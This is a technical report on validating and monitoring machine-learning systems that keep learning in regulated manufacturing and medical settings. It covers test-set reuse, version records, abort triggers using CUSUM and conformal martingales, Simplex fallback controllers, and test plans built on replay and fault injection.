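**Fresh data** are the safest remedy, and a system that keeps learning has a ready supply. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) describes test-then-train evaluation, in which each new case or block of cases first tests the model and only then trains it. Tonight's recordings can test the candidate trained on last night's, then enter the training data tomorrow. However, 30 dangerous rhythms a night are too few for a precise test, since a single miss changes the detection rate by 3.3 percentage points. A night's data may also contain no rare cases, so the company needs a stored test set for those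 and will have to reuse it.

**Limiting the information** that a test gives out makes reuse safer. Feng, Pennello and colleagues let the developer learn only whether a candidate passed. Even this leaks a little, because the developer can respond differently to each sequence of passes and failures. Over 15 tests, there are 32,767 possible candidates. A simple correction for all of them would divide an error rate of 10% by 32,767, and hardly any update could pass so strict a test. (An older approach adds random noise to the results, but it needs very large test sets.)

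**Sequential corrections** waste less of the permitted error because when a candidate passes, its share moves on to later tests. Further methods account for the similarity between successive versions, which makes their results tend to be right or wrong together. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, the simple correction approved two updates on average, and the sequential methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5. The best sequential method ended with an AUC of 0.80, against 0.75 for the simple correction. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care.

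The best method requires the developer to specify an exact updating procedure in advance. A dynamic system already has one, because software carries out its updates. If that software never receives a test result, the updates don't adapt to the test set, and the company only has to correct for the 15 tests it runs, using a significance level of about 0.67% for each. Full retraining on all the data largely meets this condition, but incremental training doesn't, because each candidate starts from the live version, which depends on earlier test results.

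Draft Annex 22 protects test data mainly by controlling access. If the test data and training data come from the same pool, the developers who train the model must never have seen the test data. The company must log every access to the test data and keep no copies elsewhere. Objects used in the final test should not have been used in training. For the heart monitor, the equivalent is to keep all of a patient's recordings in either the training data or the test data. The draft also requires the company to record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

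A sequential correction needs that record, but the draft neither requires a correction nor limits reuse. A company could use one test set 50 times, record each use and still get misleading results like those in the simulation. The access rules do not prevent this, because information leaks through the test results rather than through access to the data. For a system that learns, the draft could sensibly add a maximum number of uses, fixed in advance, after which the company replaces the set.

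### Comparing versions when the test set changes

Test sets also go out of date. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) advises updating a stored set as conditions change, for example by replacing old cases. But after an update, a candidate's score on the new set can't be compared with the live version's score on the old one.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes three measures for adaptive medical devices that separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the test. Suppose the live version scored 0.92 on the old test set and scores 0.86 on a new, harder one, while the candidate scores 0.90 on the new set. The live version's 0.06 drop comes from the harder test, and the candidate is a 0.04 improvement over the live version even though its score is below 0.92.

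- **Learning** is the candidate's score minus the live version's score on the same new set: 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04.
- **Potential** is the live version's old score minus its score on the new set: 0.92 − 0.86 = 0.06. It indicates how much the change of data has given the model to learn.
- **Retention** is a weighted sum of the candidate's scores on earlier sets, usually with less weight on older ones. If it scores 0.91 on the last set and 0.83 on the one before, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, retention is 0.878.

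Comparing headline scores would make performance appear to fall from 0.92 to 0.90, although the candidate does better than the live version on the new data. Retention adds a check for forgetting, but because it is a weighted sum, it can hide a large loss on one old dataset. The release rule should also set a separate minimum for each dataset.

### Running in parallel without effect

A candidate that passes its tests can then run beside the live version. It receives the same live inputs, and the system records its outputs without acting on them. This reveals faults that stored data cannot, such as responding too slowly or misreading the data format of a recently replaced sensor. Staff can also count disagreements between the two versions before anyone knows the right answers, and send the disputed cases to an expert.

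The length of the run depends on the rarest case it needs to include. If one vial in 100,000 has a particular crack, an inspection line has to process about 300,000 vials for a 95% chance of including at least one with that crack. At 100,000 vials a day, that takes three days. A system that trains a candidate every night would have three candidates running in parallel, and the company must decide beforehand whether later candidates may build on earlier ones that have not yet passed.

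A parallel run of the live and candidate versions can compare them fairly if the model only classifies or predicts and someone establishes the right answers. It gives weaker evidence about a model that chooses actions, because only the live version's choices are carried out. If the live version sets a moulding machine to 210 °C and the candidate would have chosen 213 °C, inspecting the part reveals only the effect of 210 °C. A parallel run also cannot reveal feedback loops that the candidate would create, because nobody acts on its outputs.

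In the first stage of the syringe project that Müller and colleagues describe, a learning tool ran beside the existing manual process. Staff could see its recommendations but remained responsible for every setting, and the team compared the expert's decisions with the tool's recommendations. This let people get used to the tool before the company paid for full validation. However, an expert who has seen the recommendation may follow it, and the agreement then looks like evidence that the tool is right. The comparison is a more informative test if the software hides the recommendation until the expert has decided.

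### Release and the version record

The software should switch versions at a clear boundary, such as between two batches of medicine, so that only one version is used for each batch. It should also confirm that the file it installs is the one that passed the checks. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, makes this easy because changing even one weight changes the code.

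A company can also use the hash to tell learning from tampering, since every legitimate version has passed the release check. If the release software adds each approved hash to a protected list, a live model whose hash is not on the list has been changed outside the release process, which justifies an alarm.

Besides the link between versions and decisions that Müller and colleagues call for, an investigator needs to know where each version came from.

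| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Each decision | Time, version, input, output, alarm threshold and what staff did in response |
| Each version | Hash, parent version, and the times it went live and was withdrawn |
| Training | Data used, data rejected and why, software version and random settings |
| Release check | Test set, number of earlier uses, and results against the live and reference versions |
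| Rejected candidates | The same training and test details, with the reason for rejection |

Suppose a hospital reports in April that the monitor missed a dangerous rhythm in a pacemaker patient on 14 March. The decision entry shows that version 73 was in use. The investigator runs the stored recording through versions 72 and 73, and only version 72 raises an alarm. The training entry shows that version 73 learned from 40 alarms that nurses on one ward had dismissed while an electrode was faulty. The company can now find every patient monitored by version 73 or later versions built on it, and run their recordings through an unaffected version. Each device must record its version in every decision entry, because the time of a decision isn't enough to identify the version if devices install updates at different times.

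Keeping all these data can conflict with privacy law. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* notes that EU data protection rules do not allow companies to keep personal data longer than necessary, and that people can ask for erasure. Once a company has deleted a patient's recordings, it can't exactly rebuild the versions trained on them, so it is better to store the versions themselves. The stored weights may need protection too, since a model can retain personal information.

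### Interim versions for models that change with every data point

If a model learns from one reading per second and each version takes up 10 megabytes, storing every version requires 864 gigabytes a day, while storing one version an hour, called a snapshot, requires only 240 megabytes. The system can also store the readings between snapshots in the order they arrived. To recover the version active at 14:37:20, an investigator loads the 14:00 snapshot and repeats the 2,240 updates that followed.

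This gives an exact copy only if the update software always produces the same result from the same readings. The company can check this routinely by repeating each hour's updates and comparing the result with the next snapshot. If the two differ, the investigator has to use the snapshots from before and after the decision, which are only substitutes for the version in use. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* warns that a test at one moment may not represent the model just before or after it, and considers periodic tests on a stored set suitable only when both the data and the model are stable.

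A stronger design separates learning from use. One copy of the model learns from every reading but controls nothing. Every hour, the system runs the release check on a snapshot of this copy and makes the snapshot the live version if it passes. The live model is always at least slightly out of date, but every decision comes from a version that the company has tested and can retrieve. Where the process changes too fast for even this delay, the company cannot check individual versions and has to rely on limits on the outputs and tests of the update procedure.

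## Defining the conditions that stop learning

A release check rejects one candidate version, but the system trains another the next night. If the data or the training process is faulty, the system will keep producing bad candidates until one passes by luck. The company therefore also needs abort triggers, which halt the learning itself.

Müller and colleagues want learning to stop and a person to be brought in when a limit is breached, but they leave the details to each company. A usable trigger has six parts: a signal, a threshold, a time window, an action, a responsible person and a condition for restart. A rule such as "stop learning if performance deteriorates" lacks most of these, so the system may install its next version before staff agree on what the rule means.

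Take the moulding machine again, whose model chooses a temperature for each batch of plastic, and assume that the model updates every night. Suppose a laboratory measures 200 randomly chosen parts a day and normally finds 2% of them out of specification. A complete trigger could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | Out-of-specification parts among the 200 that the laboratory measures each day |
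| Threshold | A running sum of evidence that failures have risen from 2% to 4% reaches 11.5 (the calculation follows below) |
| Time window | The sum carries over from day to day and from version to version. The trigger also fires if fewer than 1,000 results arrive in seven days |
| Action | The software stops training and blocks new versions at once, then reinstalls the reference version before the next batch |
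| Responsible person | The shift engineer confirms the switch within an hour; the head of quality decides on the restart |
| Restart | Staff have found the cause and removed any faulty data, and a new candidate has passed the release check |

The software must stop learning without waiting for approval, because nobody may be there at 3 a.m. to stop that night's update. Learning then stays off until a person restarts it, even if the failure rate falls. The stop must also cover everything else that changes the system's behaviour, such as automatic recalibration of thresholds, an agent's stored notes and any candidate version already waiting for release.

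### Early signals and reliable signals

The signals that appear first tend to be weak evidence of harm, while the best evidence arrives late.

| Signal | When it appears | Reliability as a sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | As soon as the data arrive | Low: many changes are harmless |
| Output shift between versions | Before release | Moderate: behaviour has changed, for better or worse |
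| Confirmed errors | When the labels arrive | High if the labelled cases are a random sample |
| Errors in a subgroup | Later still, because cases are few | High once there are enough cases |
| Limit breaches | At once | High for the breach itself, lower for the model being at fault |
| Failed release checks in a row | After several updates | Moderate: depends on why the candidates failed |
| Missing data or labels | Within hours or days | None, but the other signals stop working |

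Input drift is a change in the incoming data, such as a higher moisture content in plastic. Software can detect it without knowing the correct answers, but people are poor judges of which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digit within the image looks like the mildest distortion, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the model's accuracy.

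Confirmed errors measure harm directly, but they take time to collect, especially for a subgroup. If a special grade of plastic makes up 10% of production, the laboratory measures only about 20 parts of that grade a day. A test that needs 1,450 parts would take more than ten weeks to detect a problem with it. The laboratory can shorten the delay by measuring more of those parts and calculating their failure rate separately.

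There is no doubt when a limit has been breached, but the cause may be harmless. For example, a single faulty moisture reading may cause a request for 226 °C, which the external bound blocks. Someone should check the sensor after one blocked request, but several in a day would justify stopping the learning.

A trigger that stops learning after repeated failed release checks should count only candidates that test as clearly worse or break a limit. A candidate can also fail because it is no better than the current model. Suppose the check requires a proven improvement and passes an equally good candidate only 5% of the time. A system that works well but has nothing left to learn will then fail three checks in a row 86% of the time.

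Missing labels are dangerous because they can make the system appear to be working well. If the laboratory's data link breaks, no new failures appear and the running sum does not change, so the example trigger also fires when results are missing.

The response can be stronger when the signal is more reliable. Pausing learning for a few days usually disrupts little, so an early, unreliable signal is enough to justify it. Replacing the live version or stopping the machine is more disruptive and generally requires confirmed errors or repeated breaches, unless the possible harm is so severe that the company can't wait.

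### Repeated checks and false alarms

The risk of a false alarm grows with repeated monitoring tests, just as it does with repeated release checks. If a company runs 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, in a year when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

The figure is lower for tests that reuse some of the same data, because they are not independent, but the problem remains. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a conventional statistical bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it after every new result, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

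The Bonferroni correction would keep the risk for the year at 5% or less, but it doesn't account for the overlap between successive tests, so the tests detect real problems later than necessary.

False alarms also add up across triggers. If seven triggers each fire falsely once every 500 days, the plant will have a false alarm about every 71 days. After a few fruitless investigations, staff may begin restarting the learning without looking for a cause.

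A company can state its tolerance for false alarms as a limit on the probability of ever having one, or as an average run length, the average number of items before a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a long average doesn't rule out early false alarms. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm on the first item half the time, and otherwise after 200,000 items, has an average run length of about 100,000. They therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm within any given number of items. With their method and an average run length of 100,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 items is at most 10%.

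### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the formula as

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n))), starting from W₀ = 0.

Here x_n is the latest result, f₀(x_n) is its probability under normal conditions, and f₁(x_n) is its probability after the change the company wants to detect. A result that is more likely after the change raises the sum, and one that is less likely lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold.

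For a rise in failures from 2% to 4%, there are only two possible steps:

- A failed part adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693.
- A good part subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.

About 34 good parts cancel one failed part. At a failure rate of 2%, the sum falls by an average of 0.0063 per part, so it keeps returning to zero. At 4%, it rises by an average of 0.0079 per part.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. A threshold of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, gives an average of at least 100,000 parts between false alarms, which is 500 days at 200 parts a day. Detection takes about 11.5/0.0079, or 1,450 parts, which is just over a week. If the laboratory needs three days for its measurements, the total delay is a little over ten days, during which the system may have installed ten more versions.

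Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his proof that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms are rare.

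The figure of 100,000 parts is a lower bound, and the actual average in this example is more than 20 million. The bound is so low because it is calculated as if a new climb towards the threshold could start at every part, but when the sum is at zero, only a failed part can start one. A threshold of a little over 6 would reduce the actual average to about 100,000 parts and roughly halve the detection time. The company should confirm the lower threshold by simulation with its own production records before using it.

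The delay depends on the size of the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same for a related method for detecting harmful shifts. With the threshold at 11.5, a rise to 10% would take about 230 parts to detect, or just over a day. A rise to 3% would take about a month. At 2.5%, the sum still falls on average, and the change could go unnoticed for more than a year. The company should therefore design the test for the smallest rise that matters to it.

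In a system that learns, the CUSUM must not be reset to zero when a new version goes live. At a failure rate of 4%, it rises by only about 1.6 a day, so with a reset every night it would almost never reach 11.5. Carried over between versions, it measures the performance of the whole sequence of versions rather than that of one. The last time it was at zero is also the best estimate of when the change began. If that was nine days ago, the version installed around then is the first to examine.

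Many factory control charts judge each day's sample on its own, which catches large sudden changes but discards the evidence from earlier days. CUSUM also uses that earlier evidence, so it can detect smaller changes. Xie and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated readings whose standard deviation is 1 and whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings. The change is not visible in a plot of the readings, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 readings after it began. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

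CUSUM's main weakness is that it depends on what the company knows beforehand. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises it for strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. For a pass-or-fail result, the company needs only a reliable normal failure rate and a rate it wants to detect. But the calculation above also assumes that parts fail independently. If one bad batch of plastic spoils many parts together, the sum can jump, and false alarms will be more frequent than calculated.

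### Newer sequential methods

Conformal test martingales do not require specifying the two distributions. The software gives each new item a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error, and calculates the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that strange items will become more common.

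One of the bets in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 minus the share of items that are at least as strange as the new one. An item stranger than 95% of the others has a share of 0.05 and multiplies the money by 1.45, while an ordinary item with a share of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As long as nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever has 100 times the original stake is at most 1%. The company can therefore check after every item and raise an alarm when the money reaches 100 times the stake, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Thirteen items in a row with a share of 0.05 would be enough to trigger it.

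This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the items carries no information. Readings from a machine that warms up every morning don't meet this condition, even if nothing is wrong. The standard version can also be slow to detect a change. The gambler tends to lose money during a long quiet period and must win it back first. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They solve this by starting a new game at every item and combining the results. In one simulation, this cut the typical delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that occurred latest in the sequence. Their analysis assumes independent items and one abrupt change, so it doesn't establish the same gain for gradual wear.

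*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses these martingales to decide when a frozen model needs retraining. In its experiment on wine-quality data, the gambler's money rose sharply soon after a deliberate change to the data and reached about 10⁷⁰ times the stake. In a system that already learns, the same alarm may be a reason to stop learning, because nobody yet knows whether the new data show a real change in the process or a broken sensor.

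Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance, rather than whether the data have changed. Their method calculates an upper estimate of the error rate on the original test data and adds the tolerance, say 5 percentage points. It then keeps updating a lower estimate of the error rate in live use and raises an alarm when this exceeds that total. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the company chooses, however often it checks. The method needs a measure of error with fixed upper and lower limits and correct answers for at least some cases, though these may arrive late. The distribution of the live data may change over time.

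In a test with fog added to photographs, only the densest fog consistently caused an alarm, because lighter fog did little damage. Ignoring harmless changes is useful where staff can't investigate them all, but it makes the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation, 1,000 test cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the original error rate, on top of the 5-point tolerance. The uncertainty would be smaller for a model with few errors, but a company that wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% needs a small tolerance and a large test set.

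When live conditions drift, this method and the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both test the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. For example, if 2% of the first 10,000 parts fail and 4% of later parts fail, the true average reaches 3% only after another 10,000 parts. Starting a new test at regular intervals avoids this, but the company then has to control false alarms across all the tests.

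WATCH tries to detect problems quickly while tolerating harmless changes. If a hospital starts to treat more young patients, the method gives more weight to the young patients in its earlier data so that the old and new data are comparable. It raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or if the new patients are too different from any in the earlier data. A second monitor, which checks only the inputs, helps to distinguish these causes. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the earlier data; if only the main one does, the relation has probably changed.

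With the risk of ever raising a false alarm set at 1% for both methods, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 items to detect a harmful change on three data sets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 537 to 803. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods were instead allowed one false alarm every 20,000 items on average. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 items, and the older method took 111, 154 and 193. A company that can tolerate an occasional false alarm therefore has less reason to choose WATCH, which is more complicated.

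The WATCH guarantee depends on correct weights, which the software has to estimate from the data. After publication, Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory by adding the assumption that new items may depend on which earlier items occurred but not on their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments. The monitor also learns in use, so a regulated company needs to validate and limit it too.

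All these experiments monitored a fixed model. For a predictive system that keeps learning, the company can apply the same methods to both the reference version and the live version, using the same cases. If errors rise in both, the process has probably changed. If they rise only in the live version, the learning is the more likely cause.

### Choosing the response

There are four main responses, each more disruptive than the one before:

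1. **Stop learning but keep predicting.** This suits doubts about the next update, such as missing labels or unexplained input drift, while the live version still performs well.
2. **Return to an earlier version.** This is necessary when the live version has learned something harmful and staff can identify a version from before the damage.
3. **Switch to fixed rules.** The moulding machine could use a validated table with one temperature for each grade of plastic. This is the better choice when nobody knows how far back the damage goes.
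4. **Stop the process.** The company needs this when the fixed rules can't keep the product within specification, or when it can no longer measure whether they do.

A company doesn't have to go through these steps in order. The X-15 broke up within seconds of the oscillation starting, and a system that can fail that fast has to go straight to its safest state.

Freezing the model is the wrong response when the live version is already damaged. Suppose the moulding machine makes 20,000 parts a day and a bad update has raised its failure rate to 4%, which adds 400 bad parts a day. By the time CUSUM raises the alarm after ten days, the machine has made about 4,000 extra bad parts, which the company has to find. Freezing the model then keeps the bad update in place, so the machine goes on making bad parts at the same rate. The hospital model that learned to stop alerting staff to patients at risk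 of kidney failure is a worse case, because freezing it would keep those alerts off.

Returning to the reference version can also be a mistake. If failures have risen because a new supplier's plastic needs 213.8 °C, the reference version's 210 °C may produce even more of them. As with parallel runs, staff can't tell from existing records which temperature works better, so they could make a few hundred trial parts at each and measure them before deciding which version to run.

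An earlier version also has to remain usable. If engineers have replaced a sensor since the company validated the reference version, that version may misread the new data format. Fixed rules and manual operation can also become unusable. For example, operators who have not set a temperature themselves for a year may have forgotten how. Müller and colleagues expect written procedures for human intervention and staff qualified to run the process. Medicines regulators are still collecting views on what else is necessary. For its workshop on the draft annex, EMA asked which mechanisms would ensure timely escalation when a guardrail fails.

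### The Simplex design

Simplex builds the fallback into a system from the start. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) traces it to the problem of testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment and updating control software while it runs. The design combines an advanced controller that performs well but offers no guarantee, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches between them.

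*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, which makes it much easier to verify. The advanced controller can keep learning because its decisions take effect only while the monitor allows them.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a simulated rover that avoids obstacles. The simple controller brakes, and the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The rover must also stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, and the sensors need an allowance of 0.01 metres. At full speed, the monitor therefore has to switch before the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres.

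In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that automatically returns control to it once the system is safe and stable. Phan and colleagues also return control automatically, but they make the condition for returning it stricter than the condition for taking it away. The rover's advanced controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. If both limits were 0.41 metres, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers several times a second.

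Phan and colleagues also retrain the advanced controller while the simple one is in control. The software simulates what each action proposed by the advanced controller would have done and penalises the unsafe ones. The simple controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the advanced controller alone from 1,000 starting positions. It proposed an unsafe action in 8 runs, compared with 100 before retraining, and reached the target in 970 instead of 865. The improvement was not steady. After the first 20,000 updates, there were fewer unsafe actions, but the average score for overall performance had fallen.

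Here an unsafe proposal starts the learning, whereas an abort trigger stops it. The two rules are compatible if the retrained model can't affect the process until it has passed a release check. But retraining straight after a failure makes sense only if the system has a trustworthy source of correct answers. Phan and colleagues had such a source in their simulation, but a plant that has just discovered faulty labels doesn't.

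The same researchers tested the design on a simulated artificial pancreas, where the simple controller turns off the insulin pump. Nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received, so the monitor has to predict a dangerous fall in blood glucose and act before it happens. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the advanced controller, and the monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs. After retraining, the controller needed no intervention in the remaining 9,600 runs.

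The safety guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller learns, provided the monitor receives correct measurements and predicts the next step accurately. A patient whose body responds differently from the model could still be harmed. The design also requires a simple fallback action that is safe for at least a while, such as braking a rover or briefly turning off an insulin pump. Turning off a heart monitor's alarms would not be safe, so a heart monitor would need a cruder alarm as its fallback, for example one based only on heart rate, and nurses would have to cope with more false alarms.

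### Restarting after an investigation

Müller and colleagues treat a stop as an incident that calls for an assessment and, where applicable, an analysis of the root cause. They want the analysis to concentrate on the input data and on shifts in the model's behaviour. What staff find determines what they have to do before learning can resume:

| Cause | Before restart |
|---|---|
| Faulty data or labels | Correct the source, remove the data and rebuild every version trained on them |
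| A fault in the machine or process | Repair it and keep data from the faulty period out of training |
| A real and lasting change in the process | Validate a new reference version for the new conditions |
| A defect in the update procedure | Change the procedure and test it again as a whole |
| A false alarm | Document the evidence and restart with the same threshold |
| Unknown | Keep the learning off |

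An alarm with no known cause is easy to mistake for a false alarm, especially under pressure to resume production. Staff should call an alarm false only if they have positive evidence, such as a new random sample of 1,000 parts with a failure rate close to 2%. Raising the threshold so that the alarm won't recur changes a safety control, so it needs the same approval as the original threshold.

When a company restarts the system, it is safer to decide whether the model may control the process again before deciding whether it may learn again. The company can first run a tested version with learning switched off and confirm that failures stay near 2%. It can then let the system train candidates again but have a person release the first few.

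If the system trains on a month of data from the stop all at once, the first candidate may change more than the limit for a single update allows, and the release software will reject it. The training records should also state that an older version or fixed rules chose the temperatures during that period.

The company should also decide in advance how many stops it will accept. If a trigger causes a false alarm once every 500 days on average, the chance of three or more in a year is about 4%. Three stops in a year without a convincing explanation would therefore suggest a fault in the learning or the monitoring, and the company should run the system as a static model until it knows which.

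## Testing the learning behaviour and measuring how much of it the tests cover

A test of a static model measures how well one version works. A system that updates every night may go through 365 versions in its first year, and none of them exists when the company has to decide whether to switch the learning on. But the company already has the update procedure, its limits, the release check, the abort triggers and the fallback, which together will produce and control those versions. It can test all of these together by feeding them data and examining the versions that come out.

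Such a test is made up of learning runs. Each run passes a complete data stream through the update procedure once. For the moulding machine, a run could start with the reference version, which chooses 210 °C for the standard plastic, and feed the software a year of production data one night at a time. Each night, the software trains a candidate and installs or rejects it, as it would in the plant.

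The company has to define a failed run before it starts testing. A bad candidate is not a failure if the release check rejects it, because the check is part of what the run tests. For the moulding machine, a run could fail if:

- a live version breaks a limit on movement, or a forbidden setting reaches the heater
- more than 4% of parts are out of specification for 20 days and no trigger stops the learning
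- the final version is clearly worse than the reference version on stored cases from any grade of plastic
- the learning stops but the fallback does not take over before the next batch

A procedure that rejects every candidate could avoid all four kinds of failure without learning anything. The company should therefore also require a minimum improvement over the reference version in runs where the process changes.

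### A coverage table

A single run shows how the system behaves under one set of conditions. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, expects a certifiable test plan for aircraft controllers that learn to justify each test point and explain how all the points together give adequate coverage. A company can do this with a table of the conditions that matter and the ones its runs have included. Here is an invented example for the moulding machine, partly filled in:

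| What varies | Values to cover | Covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Tool wear, new supplier, seasonal humidity, replaced sensor | All except replaced sensor |
| Speed of change | Over a year, over a month, overnight | All three for wear; overnight only for a new supplier |
| Order of changes | New supplier before or after a mould repair | Before only |
| Subgroup | Standard plastic, special grade | Standard plastic only |
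| Starting version | Versions that choose 205, 210 and 215 °C | 210 °C only |
| Fault in data or labels | None, faulty moisture reading, wrong labels, missing labels, poisoned data | None, faulty reading, missing labels |
| Trigger | Rise in failures, missing results, repeated blocked requests | First two fired as intended; the third has never fired |
| Fallback | Reference version, fixed temperature table, manual operation | Reference version only |

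This company knows a good deal about how its system handles wear on standard plastic, but not whether the fixed temperature table works when the software switches to it. It also has not tested a model whose temperature setting has already reached 215 °C through learning, although the limits allow that version to go live.

The first six rows alone give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, or 720, combinations. Software testers often only test every pair of values at least once, which here takes at least 20 runs because there are 20 pairs of change type and data fault. That would still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as the special grade, a starting version at 215 °C and a faulty moisture reading. Engineers should add combinations based on their list of possible failures.

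There seems to be no agreed standard for how much of the learning behaviour a company has to test. For ordinary software, testers measure structural coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that the tests have run. Branch coverage doesn't work for a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever it has learned, so researchers have tried counting the neurons (the network's units) that the tests activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of such measures, notes that some give a percentage and others a count with no upper limit, so they may need converting to a common scale before they can be compared fairly.

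A higher coverage score may not mean a better test either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites studies in which tests that activated more neurons did not necessarily reveal more faults. It recommends measuring coverage against a system's specifications and hazards, and deliberately testing close to safety limits and to the switch between normal and degraded operation. The coverage table follows this approach, but choosing its rows takes judgement, and two competent companies could choose different ones.

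### Replaying recorded data in time order

The most realistic test data come from the process itself. A replay works as follows:

1. Engineers collect old production records, including the time at which each measurement and each label arrived.
2. They load the reference version into a copy of the production software, with its limits, release check and triggers.
3. They deliver the first day's data and score the live version on them before the software can train on them.
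4. The software trains and checks a candidate. Engineers then deliver the next day's data and withhold each label until its original arrival time.
5. They repeat the whole replay with learning switched off.

If the laboratory takes three days to measure parts but the replay supplies the results at once, the system will seem to adapt three days faster than it can in the plant. Repeating the replay without learning provides a comparison. If performance falls in both runs, the later data were probably harder, but if it falls only in the run with learning, the learning is the likely cause.

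Müller and colleagues argue that a company can qualify a learning pipeline, but not on a frozen data set, because the data and the system's responses keep changing. A replay only partly overcomes this, because its data change from day to day but do not respond to the model. As in a parallel run, the data include only the results of the settings the machine actually used. Replay therefore suits models that only predict or classify, while a model that chooses settings also needs to be tested on a simulated process.

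### Simulating change with a known answer

Jacklin suggests testing a learning algorithm separately on contrived aircraft models that have a single, known solution. Engineers could do the same with a simulated moulding machine whose ideal temperature they set themselves. If the ideal is 212 °C and the algorithm starts at 210 °C, it should reach 212 °C after a few updates and stay there. They can then add measurement noise and check whether it still reaches and holds that temperature.

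Next, they let the ideal temperature rise from 210 °C by 0.9 °C a month to simulate wear. The total limit of 5 °C should stop the model in the sixth month. If the model reaches 216 °C, the total limit isn't working. If the software rejects the candidates without alerting anyone, the escalation isn't working.

The same total change can have different results depending on how fast it happens. A rise of 3 °C over four months stays within the limit of 1 °C per update, but a rise of 3 °C overnight should make the software reject one candidate after another, so engineers need to test both.

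A simulator includes only the effects its builders thought of. For example, it may treat each batch of plastic as uniform when real plastic varies within a batch. Before relying on the simulator, engineers should run it with the settings from past production and check that it reproduces the recorded failures.

### Injecting faults and poisoned data

Engineers test the controls by repeating a run that passed, with one fault added at a known time. The moisture sensor might read too high from day 100, or the laboratory might swap some of its pass and fail labels. Because everything else stays the same, any difference between the two runs comes from the fault or from randomness in training. They record which control reacted first, how many parts the machine had made by then and whether the damage remained in the model after the fault ended.

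Poisoning tests should assume an attacker who knows the controls. Injecting wildly wrong readings tests only the filter for unusual data. Injecting false readings that stay just inside the filter's limit tests whether any other control catches an attack that the filter misses.

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes mutation testing, which judges a set of tests by how many deliberately introduced faults it detects. Engineers could apply this to the update procedure by making 20 weakened copies of it, such as one without the total limit and another that resets the running sum of failures after each update. If the learning runs detect 14 of the 20, the remaining six show where the company needs more tests. The company can track the share of faults detected, although this depends on which faults the engineers thought to introduce.

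### Changing the order of the data

The order in which a model learns the same things can change the result. Testing every order quickly becomes impossible, since ten blocks of data can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Curriculum-Meta Learning for Order-Robust Continual Relation Extraction* (2021) used only ten runs, rotating ten learning tasks so that each task occupied every position once. The researchers then calculated the mean and variance of accuracy for these positions.

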